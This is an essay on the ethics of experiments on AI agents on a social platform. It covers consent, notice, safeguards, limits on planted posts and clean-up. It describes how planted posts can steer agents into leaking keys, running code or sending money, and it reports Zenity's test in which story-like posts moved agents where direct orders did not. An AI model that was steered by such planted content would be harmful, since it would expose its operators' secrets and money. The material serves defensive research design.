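A University of Zurich committee had also approved the Stack Overflow experiment, whose users didn't know about the added upvotes. Wachs and colleagues based consent on the site's terms, which permit the public display and use of users' actions. Kramer and colleagues made a similar argument, and both are weak because few people who accept such terms expect to be in an experiment. A more convincing defense is that an anonymous upvote carries very little risk.

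### When the system was the subject

The closest precedents for experiments on agents may be two projects from 2021 in which researchers set out to study a system and angered the people who ran it.

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether its maintainers would catch it. They didn't tell the maintainers about the test. The university's ethics board decided that this wasn't human research. The maintainers felt that the researchers had experimented on them, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, banned contributions from the university. Maintainers then had to recheck many of the university's earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

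Researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities studied how websites respond to privacy requests. They sent automated emails, under invented names, that asked about each site's procedures and cited legal deadlines. Princeton's ethics board had concluded that the study wasn't human-subjects research. But some of the emails reached people who ran small websites alone, and several feared legal action or consulted lawyers. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised, and the team stopped sending the emails.

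In both cases the researchers wanted information about a procedure, so they could argue that they weren't studying people, but people still had to do the work. Suppose a planted post leads 1,000 agents to ask their operators a question that takes ten minutes to sort out. Together the operators lose about 167 hours, although under a strict definition none of them is a research subject.

### Matching safeguards to the risk

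Because the legal definition can miss the people at risk, researchers should choose safeguards according to what an experiment could do to operators. The following scheme is a proposal:

| Experiment | Minimum safeguard for operators |
|---|---|
| The platform company changes rankings, adds a vote or tests a routine edit to its instructions | Public notice and a way to opt out |
| An outsider plants true, harmless posts or comments | The site owner's permission, public notice and a list of agents to leave alone |
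| A researcher reads private prompts or memories, changes an operator's files, or shows agents claims about health, money or security | Each operator opts in |
| A researcher tests whether agents will reveal secrets, send money or run unknown code | No test on the live site, only on a private copy |

All four also need review by people outside the research team. Meyer suggests that a review board should include members of the group under study, so a board for an agent platform should have at least one operator. An operator may notice risks that a social scientist would miss, such as an agent being able to read its owner's bank statements.

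Public notice has to reach operators, who may never visit the site themselves. A sentence deep in the terms of service isn't enough, as the Facebook dispute showed. The platform company can email operators instead. The email should say that the site runs experiments, what kinds of changes they involve and how to opt out.

A researcher who doesn't run the platform can offer only a partial opt-out. The researcher can avoid voting for or replying to agents whose operators have opted out, but can't stop those agents from reading a planted post. The post therefore has to be harmless even to an agent whose operator objected or never saw the notice about the experiment.

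Opting in solves this only if the researcher can limit the treatment to agents whose operators agreed, for example with a filter on the operator's machine. Any agent can read a post on the open site, so researchers shouldn't post claims there that might change an agent's advice about medicine or passwords.

### If notice changes behaviour

The main objection to notifying operators is that it may change the behaviour under study. Swissinfo cites the researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who argue that people may respond differently to misinformation if they know they might encounter it. Operators who hear about an experiment may watch their agents more closely or tell them to ignore suspicious posts. The researcher could then find little influence, even though the agents would have been influenced without the warning.

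This is a serious objection to announcing the exact post or hypothesis, but a general notice can leave both out. If operators in the treatment and control groups receive the same notice, the comparison between them is still fair. The result then applies to agents whose operators know that experiments take place, which might be most agents on a site that often runs experiments.

The platform company can also measure how the notice itself affects agents' behavior. It could notify a random half of operators two weeks before the other half and compare their agents during those two weeks, with no other treatment in progress. The difference between the halves would give a rough estimate of the notice's effect, and if they behave alike, the objection is much weaker. The main experiment would begin only after everyone has received the notice.

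One advantage of experimenting on agents rather than people is that an operator can consent without telling the agent. The operator can agree to a three-month study without learning the date or content of the treatment, and the agent reads its feed as usual. However, an agent with access to its operator's email could find the invitation. It is safer to collect consent on a separate web page and ask operators not to mention the study to their agents.

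Researchers can also ask a community's representatives without informing every member. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. An experiment that poses more than minimal risk and would fail with any form of notice should run on a private copy of the site, even though the results may not carry over to the live one.

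### What a planted post may not ask for

Since a post on the open site can reach agents whose operators never agreed to anything, it should never ask an agent to:

- reveal keys, private instructions, files or facts about its operator
- run code, install software or open an outside link
- send money or buy anything
- change its memory, instructions or settings
- contact its operator or anyone else outside the site
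- repeat a text word for word, which could get it suspended

A post can lead agents to act without asking them to. When Zenity Labs tested posts on its own agents, the agents mostly ignored obvious attempts to give them orders but responded well to stories that ended with an open question. Researchers should therefore test what agents do after reading a post, as well as checking its wording for commands.

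Zenity saved a copy of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with its own and served the result to test agents that ran on several models. A researcher could also use this method to look for leaked information, changed files and unexpected spending.

Such a test has to be large to rule out rare harm. If 300 test visits produce no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 / 300). If 3,000 live agents then read the post, up to 30 of them might do something harmful. To bring that down to about one agent, the researcher needs around 9,000 test visits with no harmful action. At $0.20 each, these would cost $1,800, which most funded studies can afford. But the test agents may differ from real ones, so the researcher should still begin with a few dozen live agents and wait several days before including more.

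### Stopping, debriefing and clean-up

Before the experiment starts, the researchers should write down what would end it and give someone outside the team the power to stop it. Clear reasons to stop would be a report that an operator has lost money or files, or an agent revealing a private key in reply to a post the researchers planted.

An automatic alarm for keys would go off too often. In the data behind *Agents in the Wild*, 572 of about 483,000 posts and comments contained something that looked like a key. At that rate, 3,000 posts and comments would contain three or four matches even without an experiment. A person should therefore look at each match, but never try the key. If a key looks real, the researcher should ask the platform company to hide the text and warn the operator, whether or not the experiment caused the leak.

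After collecting the last outcomes, the researcher should tell operators what happened. An unexpected message can easily alarm people, as the Princeton and Radboud emails did, so the first lines should name the institution and say that no reply is needed. The message should then list the planted posts and their dates, correct anything false, and explain how to withdraw an agent's data or report a problem. The platform company can email this message to operators. Outside researchers can publish it on the site and reply under their own posts, but contacting thousands of operators through their X accounts would be another unrequested use of personal data.

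Researchers who post a false claim as part of an experiment should correct it quickly. Most agents stop posting on Moltbook within weeks and may miss a later correction, but they may still work for their operators and remember the claim. If leaving the claim uncorrected until the end of the study could do harm, researchers should test it on a private copy of the platform instead.

Cleaning up the site means deleting the planted posts and votes, as Wachs and colleagues did with their upvotes. An unusual but harmless phrase in each planted post would help operators find and remove any notes about the post in their agents' memory files.

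Before sharing data, the researcher should also remove keys, addresses and other private details. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* keeps all text in its original form, so a key that an agent posted by mistake may still be there after the operator has deleted the post.
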